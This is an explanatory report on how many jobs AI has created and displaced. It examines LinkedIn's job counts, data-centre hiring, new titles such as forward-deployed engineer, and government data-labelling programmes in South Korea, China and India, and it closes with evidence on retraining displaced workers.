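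Colleges and job agencies can ask an employer what share of items its staff review now and what the share was a year ago. If the share has halved, the number of items must double for the employer to need the same number of reviewers, unless each review takes longer. TikTok, one of the largest employers of moderators, had 37 per cent fewer of them in the EU at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, so a person who trained as a moderator in late 2024 would have entered the occupation just before that fall.

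## AI engineers, forward-deployed engineers and other roles announced since 2024

In January 2026, LinkedIn announced that AI had created 1.3 million jobs worldwide in two years. The figure is the strongest evidence so far that AI creates jobs in large numbers, because it appears to come from records of people who took jobs rather than from employers' plans. However, more than half of the jobs were in data annotation, and LinkedIn has not explained how it counted the jobs.

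### What LinkedIn counted

LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) counts jobs created under five titles between 2023 and 2025. Data annotators account for 774,000 of them, or 59 per cent. The other titles are AI engineer, head of AI, AI forensic analyst and forward-deployed engineer (someone a software company sends to work inside a customer's organisation). These four added about 533,000 jobs together, with each adding between 9,000 and 298,000.

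Researchers were paying people to label photographs before 2009, and Dutch employers were advertising for AI engineers in 2018. LinkedIn nevertheless claims that these roles did not exist five years ago, and calls them "highly skilled".

The report gives no method for calculating the total. Its separate measure of hiring counts members who add a new employer to their profile in the month the job began, so the jobs total probably relies on profiles too. If so, a software engineer who changes employer and becomes an "AI engineer" would add one to the total, even if the work is much the same. A person who labels data for a few hours at weekends would count as much as someone with a full-time job. A screenwriter hired for seven projects on four platforms, as Fowler was, might be counted several times. LinkedIn calls its data-centre jobs "net new" but not the AI jobs, so the AI total may include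 jobs that have already ended.

Other errors make the count too low. Many annotators in poorer countries probably have no LinkedIn profile, and the count leaves out engineers who build AI products under an older title.

If the 774,000 annotators worked 29 paid hours a week, the median in the American survey of data workers, their work would equal about 560,000 full-time jobs. At six hours a week, the average implied by Mercor's accounts, it would equal about 116,000.

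LinkedIn also claims that AI is "creating more jobs than it is replacing" in the near term, but it does not estimate how many jobs AI has replaced. Instead, it points out that hiring has slowed about as much in jobs with little exposure to AI as in exposed ones such as marketing and customer support, and that the slowdown in the United States has followed interest rates. This is reasonable evidence that AI was not the main cause of the slowdown by late 2025, but it does not show that AI has created more jobs than it has replaced. LinkedIn also has a commercial interest in optimism, since it sells the recruitment and training products that the report recommends.

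### Data-centre jobs

LinkedIn's second total is more than 600,000 net new data-centre jobs worldwide in a single year. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, calls them "AI-enabled". But data centres also run websites, email and company records, and LinkedIn does not count separately the jobs that depend on AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell general cloud computing, created the most of these jobs.

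The total includes people who work away from the data centres. Technicians made up 12 per cent of recent hires and data-centre engineers 9 per cent, but the ten most common roles also included software engineers and "data specialists". Those ten roles covered 41 per cent of hires, so most hires were in jobs that the report does not name.

These jobs may still be the most useful in LinkedIn's figures for displaced workers without degrees. Five of the ten common roles, which account for 20 per cent of hires, do not usually require a bachelor's degree. If those five also made up 20 per cent of the net gain, that would be about 120,000 jobs. The real number could be quite different, because some hires replace people who have left. Displaced workers would also need to live near a data centre.

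The two totals can't be added to get 1.9 million jobs created by AI, because one is a net figure for a single year and the other covers two years and may not subtract losses.

### Who gets AI jobs

LinkedIn also publishes a yearly ranking of the 25 fastest-growing jobs in the United States. In the 2026 edition, AI engineer ranked first and data annotator fourth, and AI consultants and researchers were near the top, according to KFI AM 640's *AI Jobs Are Exploding* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US* lists healthcare reimbursement specialists sixth. The ranking does not measure the number of jobs.

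The 2026 ranking also covers only jobs that members started between January 2023 and July 2025, according to NewsNation. A college that opened an annotation course because of it would have relied on hiring data from before the cuts at xAI and Mercor in autumn 2025.

Women made up 26 per cent of the people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other occupations, according to LinkedIn figures published in August 2026 and reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*. Men took 82 per cent of the new jobs as "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to people who combine research and engineering. The median advertised pay was $223,000 for that job and $51,000 for data annotators, who were split about equally between men and women. HR Brew reports that women held 13 per cent of executive posts at AI companies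 across 27 countries.

AI jobs are also hard to enter without a degree. According to CIO Dive, 91 per cent went to people with a bachelor's degree or more, as did more than 95 per cent of the best-paid positions. The average salary was about $177,000 for AI roles and $80,000 for others. In *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, Burleigh (2026) presents this gap of almost $100,000 as money women could be missing out on. But the two averages describe people with different qualifications, so they do not show what a particular woman would gain by moving into an AI job.

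The August figures are hard to reconcile with the January total. If annotators made up 59 per cent of AI hires in the United States and half of them were women, women would make up at least 30 per cent of AI hires even if every engineer were a man, but the reported share is 26 per cent. Either most of the annotators in LinkedIn's world total live outside the United States, or the August study defined AI roles more narrowly. Either way, the typical job among the 1.3 million is not the $177,000 job reported in the headlines.

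### Which titles form a distinct job

Advertisements offer a way to test whether a new title describes a distinct job. Rawat searched them for small groups of similar jobs that did not fit existing clusters, then scored each group from 0 to 1 on six measures:

- how similar the advertisements were to each other
- how often they asked for skills that are rare in the O\*NET database
- how different they were from established groups of jobs
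- whether O\*NET had a matching occupation
- whether their number kept growing
- whether different job sites described the same skills

The last two were the strongest predictors of which groups would last. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed that 77 per cent of the groups scoring above 0.75 were coherent new occupations.

The table gives the results for the third quarter of 2024.

| Title | Advertisements | Score | Became a stable group? |
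|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 | 0.82 | Yes |
| AI safety researcher | 87 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 | 0.76 | Yes |
| LLM operations | 51 | 0.63 | Partly |
| AI tutor | 44 | 0.61 | No |
| AI content moderator | 38 | 0.48 | No |

Foundation model engineers build the large models that other products depend on, and agent systems engineers build software that carries out multi-step tasks. LLM operations workers keep language models running. Rawat found that advertisements for LLM operations jobs formed part of an existing machine-learning specialism.

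The four titles that passed the test had 362 advertisements between them, about 2 per cent of that quarter's sample. Passing means that employers describe a recognisable job, but they may be hiring few people to do it. Prompt engineers scored highest, for example, and employers were hiring very few of them. One of the six measures is also too easy for technology jobs to pass, because O\*NET puts unclassified computing work in a general category and Rawat's method therefore treats almost any new computing title as unmatched. When Rawat searched O\*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026, the top result was a category for entertainers and sports performers.

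The two clear failures, AI tutor and AI content moderator, were among the easier jobs for displaced workers to enter. Advertisements for AI content moderators surged and then collapsed within one or two quarters. Some people did work as AI tutors, since xAI gave its annotators that title, but a job seeker who searched for it would have found advertisements for school tutoring mixed with those for work on language models.

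### Is "AI engineer" new work?

LinkedIn reports that the number of AI engineers has grown 13-fold since 2023. It also reports that hiring of entry-level software engineers is at a record low while the estimated number of computer science graduates is at a record high. These trends are consistent with employers renaming software jobs, but also with a real shift of work towards AI.

Employers have been adding "AI" to job titles. An analysis by the job site Indeed, cited by PYMNTS, found that the number of frequently advertised titles mentioning AI rose from 264 in 2022 to 822 in early 2026. Nearly two-thirds were outside traditional technology fields, including "AI marketing manager", which sounds much like a marketing manager who uses AI. Rawat found the same problem in two groups of engineering advertisements, which looked new because they used fashionable technical terms but described the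 same duties as existing machine-learning engineering jobs.

Résumés are stronger evidence because workers write them to describe what they have done. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) examined 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. It tested for a shared vocabulary and for a group of people with similar wider skills and backgrounds, both of which Nordfors argues an occupation needs.

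1. Software finds which words appear together on résumés more often than they would by chance. To work out what chance would produce, it shuffles the words among the résumés 200 times.

2. It compares the people who use those words, to see whether they form a distinct group.

3. It removes the vocabulary and checks whether the people still resemble each other. If the vocabulary holds the group together, removing it should make the group fall apart.

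The method correctly identified two established occupations. For AI, it detected a vocabulary that formed rapidly in early 2024, but the people who used it remained spread across existing careers and did not become a distinct group. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through many occupations and has not yet produced one of its own.

Nordfors works for BOLD, which supplied the résumés from its résumé-building tools. People who use such tools are mostly looking for work, so the data may miss engineers whom recruiters approach directly. Nordfors also tested AI workers as a whole and could have overlooked a small, distinct group within them. This may be why Rawat found coherent demand for specialists such as agent systems engineers. The two results are compatible because employers can describe a job consistently before many people have made a career of it.

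New tasks can also appear without a new title. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used language models to estimate how far AI could speed up the tasks in each of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The average rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about 52 per cent of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and about 39 per cent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. A count of titles therefore misses much of the change and includes some jobs whose tasks have hardly changed.

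Most AI engineering is probably a specialism within software engineering. It would still count as new work under the method of Autor and colleagues, which accepts job titles that add a new specialism or tool. For transition planning, who gets hired matters more than this classification, and the best-qualified applicant for an AI engineering job is usually someone who can already write software.

### Forward-deployed engineers

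The forward-deployed engineer has a clearer job description. Business software often doesn't work immediately because a customer's data sits in old systems and its security rules block outside tools. The engineer writes the code that connects the software to those systems. Rijo (2026) explains in *Forward-deployed engineer* that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, separated engineers who build one feature for many customers from those who fit the whole product to one customer. Palantir's technology chief dates the title to 2007, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dates it to 2011. Unlike "AI Solutions Architect", the title then spread to other employers, including OpenAI, Amazon and advertising-technology companies.

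Job advertisements were more than 1,000 per cent higher from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and more than 4,600 per cent above their 2023 level, according to Lightcast data cited by Fore (2026) in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*. These figures imply that advertisements roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, then grew more than 11-fold in a year. Technology advertisements as a whole rose 13 per cent.

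None of these figures gives the number of advertisements. Palantir, the best-known employer, had about four dozen openings in September 2026. A month later, *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) put the number at two major employers in the thousands. According to Rijo, Amazon's teams have five or six engineers and spend about 45 days on each project. At that pace, a team could complete about eight projects a year, so 1,000 projects a year would need only 625 to 750 engineers.

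Fore reports a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 for forward-deployed engineers, compared with about $145,000 for software engineers, and pay of up to $400,000 at Anthropic. Palantir compares the role to being chief technology officer of a start-up. Employers want experienced programmers who can also deal with executives, so few displaced office workers could move directly into the job.

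Growth in Indian job postings for forward-deployed engineers slowed sharply in summer 2026. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reports Indeed's finding that there were about 19 times as many postings in June as a year earlier, nearly 16 times as many in July and just over six times as many in August. Part of the slowdown may come from a higher starting point in August 2025, but Indeed also describes demand as easing after June. Indeed argues that the hiring reflects a deeper change in how companies use technology, though two months is too short a period to settle that.

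Palantir's history is a better guide to how long the work lasts. Until about 2016 it employed more forward-deployed engineers than conventional software engineers. According to Rijo, Foundry, the platform it launched that year, took over much of their custom work, and many of them moved to the main engineering teams. Companies want engineers to feed useful code back into the product, so each project can reduce the work needed on the next. New customers and more ambitious uses may outweigh that reduction for years. If they don't, the engineers can probably return to ordinary software jobs, as Palantir's did, which makes this a much safer choice than annotation.

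### Chief AI officers and agent managers

Chief AI officers and heads of AI are senior managers who choose where an organisation uses AI. Shapero reports a surge in head-of-AI positions in six countries but does not give numbers for each country. PYMNTS reports pay of $200,000 to more than $500,000 for chief AI officers. Few organisations need more than one, and some will give the title to an existing technology chief, so the role is unlikely to employ many displaced workers.

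Agent managers, who assign work to AI agents and check the results, could become much more numerous if companies use agents widely. Reliable counts of vacancies for them are hard to find. The title is not among LinkedIn's five, and the agent role Rawat identified is for people who build agents. Existing managers and specialists may direct agents as part of their jobs, much as they learned to write prompts. In that case the work would grow without producing many vacancies.

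### The shortfall in American office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implied. Their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, calculates that the trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs by now. The actual number is about 31.9 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

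The shortfall is the gap between actual and projected employment, so most of the missing jobs never existed. The researchers attribute it to people not being hired in the first place. The result depends heavily on the projection. If projected growth in white-collar employment since 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point lower each year, the whole gap would disappear. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large. It covered a different group of office-based sectors and found employment about 8 per cent below trend, compared with about 4.5 per cent in the November report.

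The researchers call AI only a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their most specific evidence is that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while that share hardly changed across the broader economy. LinkedIn had found no special effect on entry-level hiring, but its figures stop in 2025, so the two findings may apply to different periods.

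Subtracting LinkedIn's 1.3 million new jobs from the shortfall of 1.5 million would be wrong for two reasons. First, LinkedIn's total is global, while the shortfall covers only the United States. If a third of the 533,000 jobs outside annotation were American, they would equal about 12 per cent of the shortfall. Second, the shortfall already accounts for new jobs, because the 31.9 million includes AI engineers on American companies' payrolls.

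Contract annotators complicate the comparison further. Levanon's estimate used government payroll figures, which exclude independent contractors. An analyst whose job was eliminated and who now trains models for a few hours a week would therefore still be missing from white-collar employment, while their LinkedIn profile could add one to the count of jobs that AI has created.

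## Government programmes built on predicted AI jobs

Governments in South Korea, China and India planned for AI jobs before anyone had counted them. South Korea paid companies to hire data labellers during the pandemic. China is setting up labelling centres, many in poorer regions. India's government think tank published a roadmap in 2025 that projects up to 4 million new jobs.

### South Korea's labelling projects

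South Korea's science ministry began paying for AI training data in 2017, at first in modest sums. Joesulgina's *Full-scale Construction of 'Data Dam'... 20 Types of AI Training Data Selected* reports that the first round of 2020 funded 20 projects, twice as many as the year before, with 39 billion won.

During the pandemic, the government turned data labelling into a job-creation scheme. It put another 292.5 billion won into the work through an emergency budget and made it a core project of the Digital New Deal, its digital investment plan for recovery. According to Koo's *Catching Two Rabbits of Jobs and AI Future*, the ministry announced in September 2020 that the money would pay for 150 types of dataset in ten fields. About 584 companies and institutions would take part, and the ministry required them to employ workers directly. The "two rabbits" in the title are jobs and data for the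 AI industry.

Some of the work went to people who had long struggled to find jobs, rather than to people who had lost jobs to AI. Testworks, a labelling company, offered crowd work to women returning after career breaks and to people with developmental disabilities, according to Kim's *Vice Minister of Economy and Finance Visits AI Training Data Company*. A vice finance minister visited the company in June 2020 and stressed the need for jobs that people could do without meeting face to face.

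Reliable figures are hard to find for how many people the companies hired, for how long, at what pay, and what they did afterwards. The budget gives only a rough idea. If half of the 292.5 billion won went on wages of 2 million won a month, it would pay for about 73,000 months of work. A government could truthfully announce that as 12,000 jobs if each lasted six months, or 6,000 if each lasted a year.

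In May 2021 the ministry launched a second round of projects, which relied on crowd workers, and planned to build 1,300 types of data by 2025 (Cha, *Government Launches 2nd Call for AI Training Data Construction Project*). Officials still presented job creation as one of the benefits.

The state auditor examined the results in August 2026. MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026) reports that the science ministry spent over 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on 908 datasets from 2017 to 2024. Some public datasets were difficult or impossible to use for training because labels were wrong or matched to the wrong files. Agencies had also paid for similar data twice. For example, the privacy regulator had built a set of 1,000 images of mouths, all similar in subject to images in a dataset the science ministry already had.

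The auditors blamed weak coordination between agencies and uneven quality checks. The hurry to create jobs may also have lowered quality, since a company that must hire hundreds of beginners at once has little time to train them, but MLex's summary of the audit does not mention this. Bad data also harms the workers, because a dataset that nobody uses brings no repeat orders and the jobs end when the public money runs out.

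The government has since cut much of that funding. A related scheme gave small companies vouchers to buy or process data. According to Digital Today, its budget fell 96 per cent, from 265.7 billion won in 2022 to 9.35 billion won in 2026, as the government moved towards helping companies adopt AI more broadly. In 2025 the government also gave 15 billion won for data to five teams that were building large Korean models. According to Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026), each team chose the data it needed. The teams produced 29 datasets, including text for basic training and examples for testing whether a model is safe. This approach is no longer mainly a way to employ people, and it should waste less because the people who commission the data also use it.

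이 (2026), in *AI 사회적 영향 조사에 노동자 배제…정부 "거버넌스 구축"*, reported that the lawmaker Kim Sun-min had criticised a state study of AI's effects on employment and daily life for leaving out workers' views. The government promised to involve labour groups more.

### China's plan for the labelling industry

China's labour ministry recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in February 2020. Almost five years later, four government bodies issued a plan for the data-labelling industry, NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), which aims for growth of more than 20 per cent a year until 2027. Local governments are to set up labelling centres, state bodies are to buy labelling services, and colleges are to work with companies on training. Officials are to write or revise national standards for jobs in AI training and labelling, and to arrange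 for workers to earn certificates at different skill levels.

The plan has no target for the number of jobs. If the industry's revenue and output per worker both grow 20 per cent a year, employment stays the same. The plan encourages higher output per worker by supporting research into software that labels data, reviews labels and assesses their quality. Such software has already taken over much routine labelling elsewhere.

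The plan also favours better-educated workers. It calls for "high-end professionals" and for tools that help experts record their reasoning step by step. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published an English translation, concluded that the government envisions a high-tech industry staffed by highly educated people rather than by poorly paid workers with little schooling. A 2026 Chinese article, *高端数据标注人才缺口成因解析与破局路径*, puts the shortage of high-end annotators at around a million and attributes it partly to an education system that has not kept up. The article draws on a discussion forum, so the figure is better treated as an estimate by people in the field than as a count of vacancies.

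The National Data Administration announced seven data-labelling bases in April 2024, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the administration added 32 cities in August 2026, for a total of 39, and that the new projects cover healthcare, transport, manufacturing and robots.

### Labelling as poverty relief

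Local officials in China were using data labelling to fight poverty before the national plan. For *科技資本與地方發展的糾葛*, 吳 and 夏 spent time in 2019 and 2020 at a labelling base that the local government ran with a large technology company in a poverty-relief community. They found that as the AI industry's demand for data grew, the work became more commercial and moved onto platforms, and its ties to the community weakened. Managers had at first relied mostly on consent, but they moved towards stricter control with the help of digital tools. The researchers considered this control harsher than the discipline of industrial-era factories. They regard a change in the local government's role as decisive in the base's transformation.

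The officials wanted steady work for poor residents, while the company wanted data on time and at a good price. The jobs changed when the company's needs changed. The study covers only one base, but any programme that depends on a private customer runs the same risk.

### Who labels data in Guizhou

Guizhou, a relatively poor province in the south-west, has made data labelling a priority. More than 10,000 people there worked in labelling by December 2025, according to 环球网. At the end of February 2026, the provincial capital, Guiyang, and the neighbouring Gui'an district had 62 labelling companies with 6,194 workers, according to the city's Communist Party newspaper, 贵阳日报 (2026). These counts cover people working at companies, so they are a better measure of employment than a platform's registrations. However, the government's definition of labelling also includes cleaning, sorting and checking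 data.

贵阳日报 also reports that one Guiyang district charges eligible labelling companies no rent and sets aside 10 million yuan a year for the industry. That is roughly 7,700 yuan for each of the district's 1,300 or so labelling workers. A manager from Sichuan estimated that operating in Guiyang cost about 20 per cent less than in cities such as Chengdu or Xi'an, because electricity, internet access and labour were cheaper. Companies that came to save money may leave if they find somewhere cheaper.

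A companion article in 贵阳日报 (2026) profiles several workers. Deng Sisi, 21, came as an intern from a vocational college in a group of more than 70. Quite a few of the others quit because the work was so monotonous. He Jiangxue, one of the first interns, rose from labeller to quality inspector, team leader and then manager. Tang Liang, who has a physical disability, was recovering from a car accident when his brother told him about labelling. He learned the job in a week and earns about 3,500 yuan a month, with free housing and a canteen. Tian Yazhou left a finance job because it felt like a dead end and spent a year learning the new trade.

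The newspaper probably chose people whose stories had gone well, but none of the four had lost a job to AI. Most of the recruits it describes are students and people who have trouble finding other work nearby. Labelling can be a real improvement for them, but their experience doesn't show that a displaced bank clerk or factory inspector would move into labelling work.

The pay is low by national standards. Tang's wage is about 42,000 yuan a year, 59 per cent of the 2025 average for urban private companies (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*). Some of the gap reflects lower wages and living costs in Guizhou, and free housing offsets part of it. Another Guiyang labeller, a vocational college graduate, told 贵阳晚报 (2026) that his basic pay and commission came to 6,000 yuan in his best months. If he earned that every month, he would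 just reach the national average.

Guiyang's growth targets are hard to reconcile. The city wants its labelling industry to exceed 800 million yuan in revenue in 2026 and to have several centres with 10,000 workers each. Companies took in 134 million yuan in January and February, so they could meet the revenue target without growing. With two full centres, 800 million yuan would be 40,000 yuan per worker, less than Tang's annual wage. The centres may be a goal for later years, but either revenue has to grow much faster than the target suggests or the city will have far fewer labellers than it hopes.

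Guizhou's colleges also produce about 53,000 graduates a year in fields related to big data, five times the number of labellers in the province at the end of 2025. One college uses real labelling orders in its courses and has introduced more than 1,000 students to the industry. If demand moves to doctors and engineers, as the national plan intends, these students will have trained for the part of the industry that software is taking over, and Deng is already studying for a higher qualification.

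A project director at one Guiyang company expects demand for driving data to grow at least tenfold as cars take over more of the driving, and the company plans to expand to between 800 and 1,000 staff this year. Another company has orders until November. Software can produce many of the labels for driving data, so employment may not rise tenfold even if demand does.

### India's projection of 4 million jobs

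India's government has published a forecast and a proposal, so there are no participants to track yet. Its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, produced the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) with the consultancy BCG and the technology industry association NASSCOM. The roadmap warns that by 2031 India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create "up to 4 million new opportunities", depending on what the country does.

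The detailed projections cover technology staff and customer-service staff.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, weak response | 2031, strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5 to 8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2 to 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |
| Both | 9.5 to 10.5 million | 7.8 million | 13.1 million |

In the better case, India would have 2.6 to 3.6 million more jobs than in 2023, not 4 million. The 4 million equals the gap between the two technology projections, 6 million and 10 million, but NITI Aayog does not explain how it arrived at the figure. In the worse case, the two workforces together would lose 1.7 to 2.7 million jobs. That is more than the 1.5 million in the foreword, which seems to cover only technology staff.

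These figures are also totals for whole workforces, not counts of AI jobs. Many of the 13.1 million would be ordinary programmers and call-centre agents. Some of the customer-service jobs would come from other countries, because software that softens accents and translates speech makes it easier for companies to move calls to India. The agents who now answer those calls would lose their work.

The technology projection depends on two rates. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow 3 to 9 per cent a year and the price clients pay per full-time worker to rise 5 to 8 per cent a year. The number of workers is revenue divided by revenue per worker, so it grows only if the industry's revenue grows faster than the price per worker.

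- If revenue grows 9 per cent a year and the price per worker 5 per cent, employment rises by about 35 per cent in eight years, from 7.5 to 8 million to slightly more than 10 million.
- If revenue grows 3 per cent and the price per worker 8 per cent, employment falls by about 32 per cent.
- At the middle of both ranges, 6 and 6.5 per cent, employment falls by about 4 per cent.

The calculation is rough, because NITI Aayog extended its estimate for IT services to technology staff in other industries. It still suggests that the 10 million figure depends on the most favourable combination of assumptions, and that the middle of the range is a small loss. Training programmes also cannot address several of the pressures on employment that NITI Aayog lists, such as foreign competitors that rely on AI and geopolitical instability.

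The roadmap is more specific about which jobs are at risk. It predicts that AI will take over most of the work of junior software testers and of first-line support agents, who reset passwords and sort requests. It suggests that support agents could move up to more complex cases, but there are fewer of those, so there may not be enough work for everyone.

NITI Aayog's roadmap, published in October 2025, lists prompt engineers, AI architects and engineers who use AI to run computer systems as the most common new roles in companies. Business writers had declared the prompt engineer obsolete months earlier. Other jobs the roadmap suggests, such as "neurohaptic engineer", resemble the titles Cognizant invented in 2017. As evidence that AI already creates jobs, the roadmap cites the outsourcing company Teleperformance, which reported thousands of new annotators, AI trainers and prompt engineers.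 Teleperformance's head in India sat on the roadmap's expert council.

It also cites the World Economic Forum's 2023 forecast of 69 million new roles by 2027, alongside 83 million jobs facing disruption. On those figures, losses would exceed gains by 14 million, so the forecast gives little reason for optimism.

NITI Aayog's main proposal is an India AI Talent Mission to coordinate training across ministries. For people already working in technology, it suggests flexible master's degrees and doctorates. These degrees would suit an experienced engineer, but a laid-off support agent without a computing degree would have little chance of admission. The proposal also includes grants and fast-track visas, but these are meant to attract researchers from abroad rather than help workers in India who are at risk of losing their jobs to AI.

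### A year later in India

A later study from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), repeats the figure of 4 million but stresses that reaching it depends on investment in training. The study also says its evidence cannot show how many of the new roles are going to people displaced from the old ones.

Early hiring appeared weak. Ravindran and colleagues cite a press report that India's largest IT companies added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. To reach 10 million technology workers by 2031, India would need to add at least 250,000 a year from 2023. The largest companies employ only part of that workforce, and Indian offices of foreign companies may have hired more, but this start was far from the better case.

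The prospects for call-centre staff depend heavily on the price of AI. Ravindran and colleagues compare industry price guides and estimate that a human agent in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, while a professionally managed voice AI system costs 4 to 9 rupees. These figures come from suppliers and have not been audited. The gap could close, because Gartner expects the cost of resolving a customer's problem with generative AI to exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost. But Gartner has a poor record of predicting dates, so a ministry should not count on the gap closing.

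India's national NAMASTE programme does begin with workers whose jobs the government wants to end. It has registered tens of thousands of sewer and septic-tank workers, and its aims include moving people out of hazardous work. There were 498 officially recorded deaths from cleaning sewers by hand between January 2019 and June 2026. Chennai's water board began using robots in April 2024, and they cleaned more than 5,000 manholes and drains in the first year. Some of the registered workers could become robot operators, but Ravindran and colleagues found no public count of how many had. One robot and its operator may also replace several cleaners, so the number of people registered is no guide to the number of new jobs.

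### Training without a job title

Some governments teach general AI skills instead of preparing people for a specific job, so the training is still useful when a job title disappears. In June 2025 the British government and a group of technology companies pledged to train 7.5 million workers in basic AI skills by 2030.

It is hard to know whether this training works because governments tend to report only how many people started or finished a course. NITI Aayog notes that Saudi Arabia has trained more than 779,000 people in AI, about one in 45 residents, but that figure doesn't measure what they can now do or earn. Enrolment is a poor measure too. In India, a programme run with Microsoft signed up 1.86 million undergraduates for virtual internships, but few completed them.

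Singapore, by contrast, trained people for a specific job and reported whether they found one. According to NITI Aayog, it trained more than 200 AI engineers, of whom 95 per cent found work, and funded more than 100 AI projects at $250,000 each. A placement rate is much better evidence than enrolment, though it would be more informative beside the rate for similar engineers who did not take part. The programme was also tiny, so it is weak evidence of whether India could find jobs for hundreds of thousands of junior testers and support agents, most of whom would start with fewer qualifications.

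## Retraining displaced workers when new roles are hard to predict

Some of the AI engineers Singapore trained would have found jobs without the course. To learn what training adds, researchers have to compare trainees with similar people who were not trained. The best comparisons come from the United States and mostly concern established occupations, such as truck driver and computer technician. Training for jobs that exist only in a forecast is unlikely to work better than training for established ones.

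### Federal job training

The US Labor Department funded a randomised trial of its two main programmes for low-income adults and laid-off workers. According to Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, researchers assigned more than 34,000 people in 28 areas to three groups, mostly in 2012. One group could use only basic services, such as self-service help with finding and applying for jobs. The second could also meet advisers and take skills assessments. The third could do all of this and apply for money for a training course.

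Access to advisers raised earnings. In a survey covering 30 months, people who could see an adviser reported earning about $7,100, or 20 per cent, more than people with basic services alone. Government wage records showed a gain of $3,300, or 7 per cent, over 36 months. The records leave out self-employment and undeclared work, while the survey relied on people's memories, so the true gain may lie in between. Both gains are large given that people with access to advisers received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help. Advisers may also have steered people towards better courses, since those with access earned more credentials even though the programmes did not pay for their training.

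Offering money for training as well made no detectable difference to earnings. But this was a weak test of training itself, because 41 per cent of people who could not get the money took a course anyway, compared with 50 per cent of those who could. If a course raised a trainee's earnings by $5,000, the 9-percentage-point difference in enrolment would raise average earnings in the group offered the money by only $450, which researchers could easily miss.

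The match between courses and jobs matters more for planners. Of the people in the funded group who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 per cent found a job in it. About one in five trainees left a course before finishing. The trainees were preparing for occupations that already existed, although unemployment was about 8 per cent at the time.

### Longer courses for workers who lost jobs to trade

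Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme created in 1974 for workers who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring, could pay for about two years of training and extend unemployment benefits in the meantime. Government investigators decided which layoffs qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used these differences to estimate the programme's effects on about 300,000 workers.

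People who took up the help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers. Roughly a third of the gain came from higher wages. The yearly advantage shrank, however, and had disappeared by the tenth year. The gains faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete.

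Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits another $15,000, so two years of both cost about as much as the worker eventually gained. Hyman puts the rate of return at 0 to 9.1 per cent, and considers this a lower bound because some eligible workers never enrolled and the programme may have kept others off disability benefits.

An earlier evaluation, published by Mathematica in 2012, was less favourable. It compared trainees with similar people claiming unemployment benefits and found that training had little effect on whether people were working or studying. But the trainees had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the financial crisis, and the researchers followed them for only four years. Many people in the comparison group had looked for work before the crisis. Trainees on a two-year course risk finishing in a downturn even when the subject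 is well chosen.

### Courses designed with local employers

Short courses have worked best when local employers helped to shape them. Sector programmes choose an industry that is hiring nearby, screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and use their employer contacts to help graduates find jobs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. In the three that covered programmes lasting a year or less, participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more than the control group in the second year. Where researchers followed people for five years or more, the gains in the latest year were still 12 to 34 per cent. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working.

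The best-known provider is Per Scholas, which runs a 15-week computing course in the Bronx. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that participants earned $42,000 (16 per cent) more than the control group over ten years, at a cost of about $8,000 each in 2025 prices. The gain fell to 5 or 6 per cent in the last two years, too small to distinguish from chance. Generative AI is an unlikely cause, since nearly all of the ten years had passed before ChatGPT had been available for long.

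Year Up, a year-long programme for people aged 18 to 24, has even larger effects. Arnold Ventures reported in February 2026 that its participants earned $8,251 (30 per cent) more than the control group in the seventh year.

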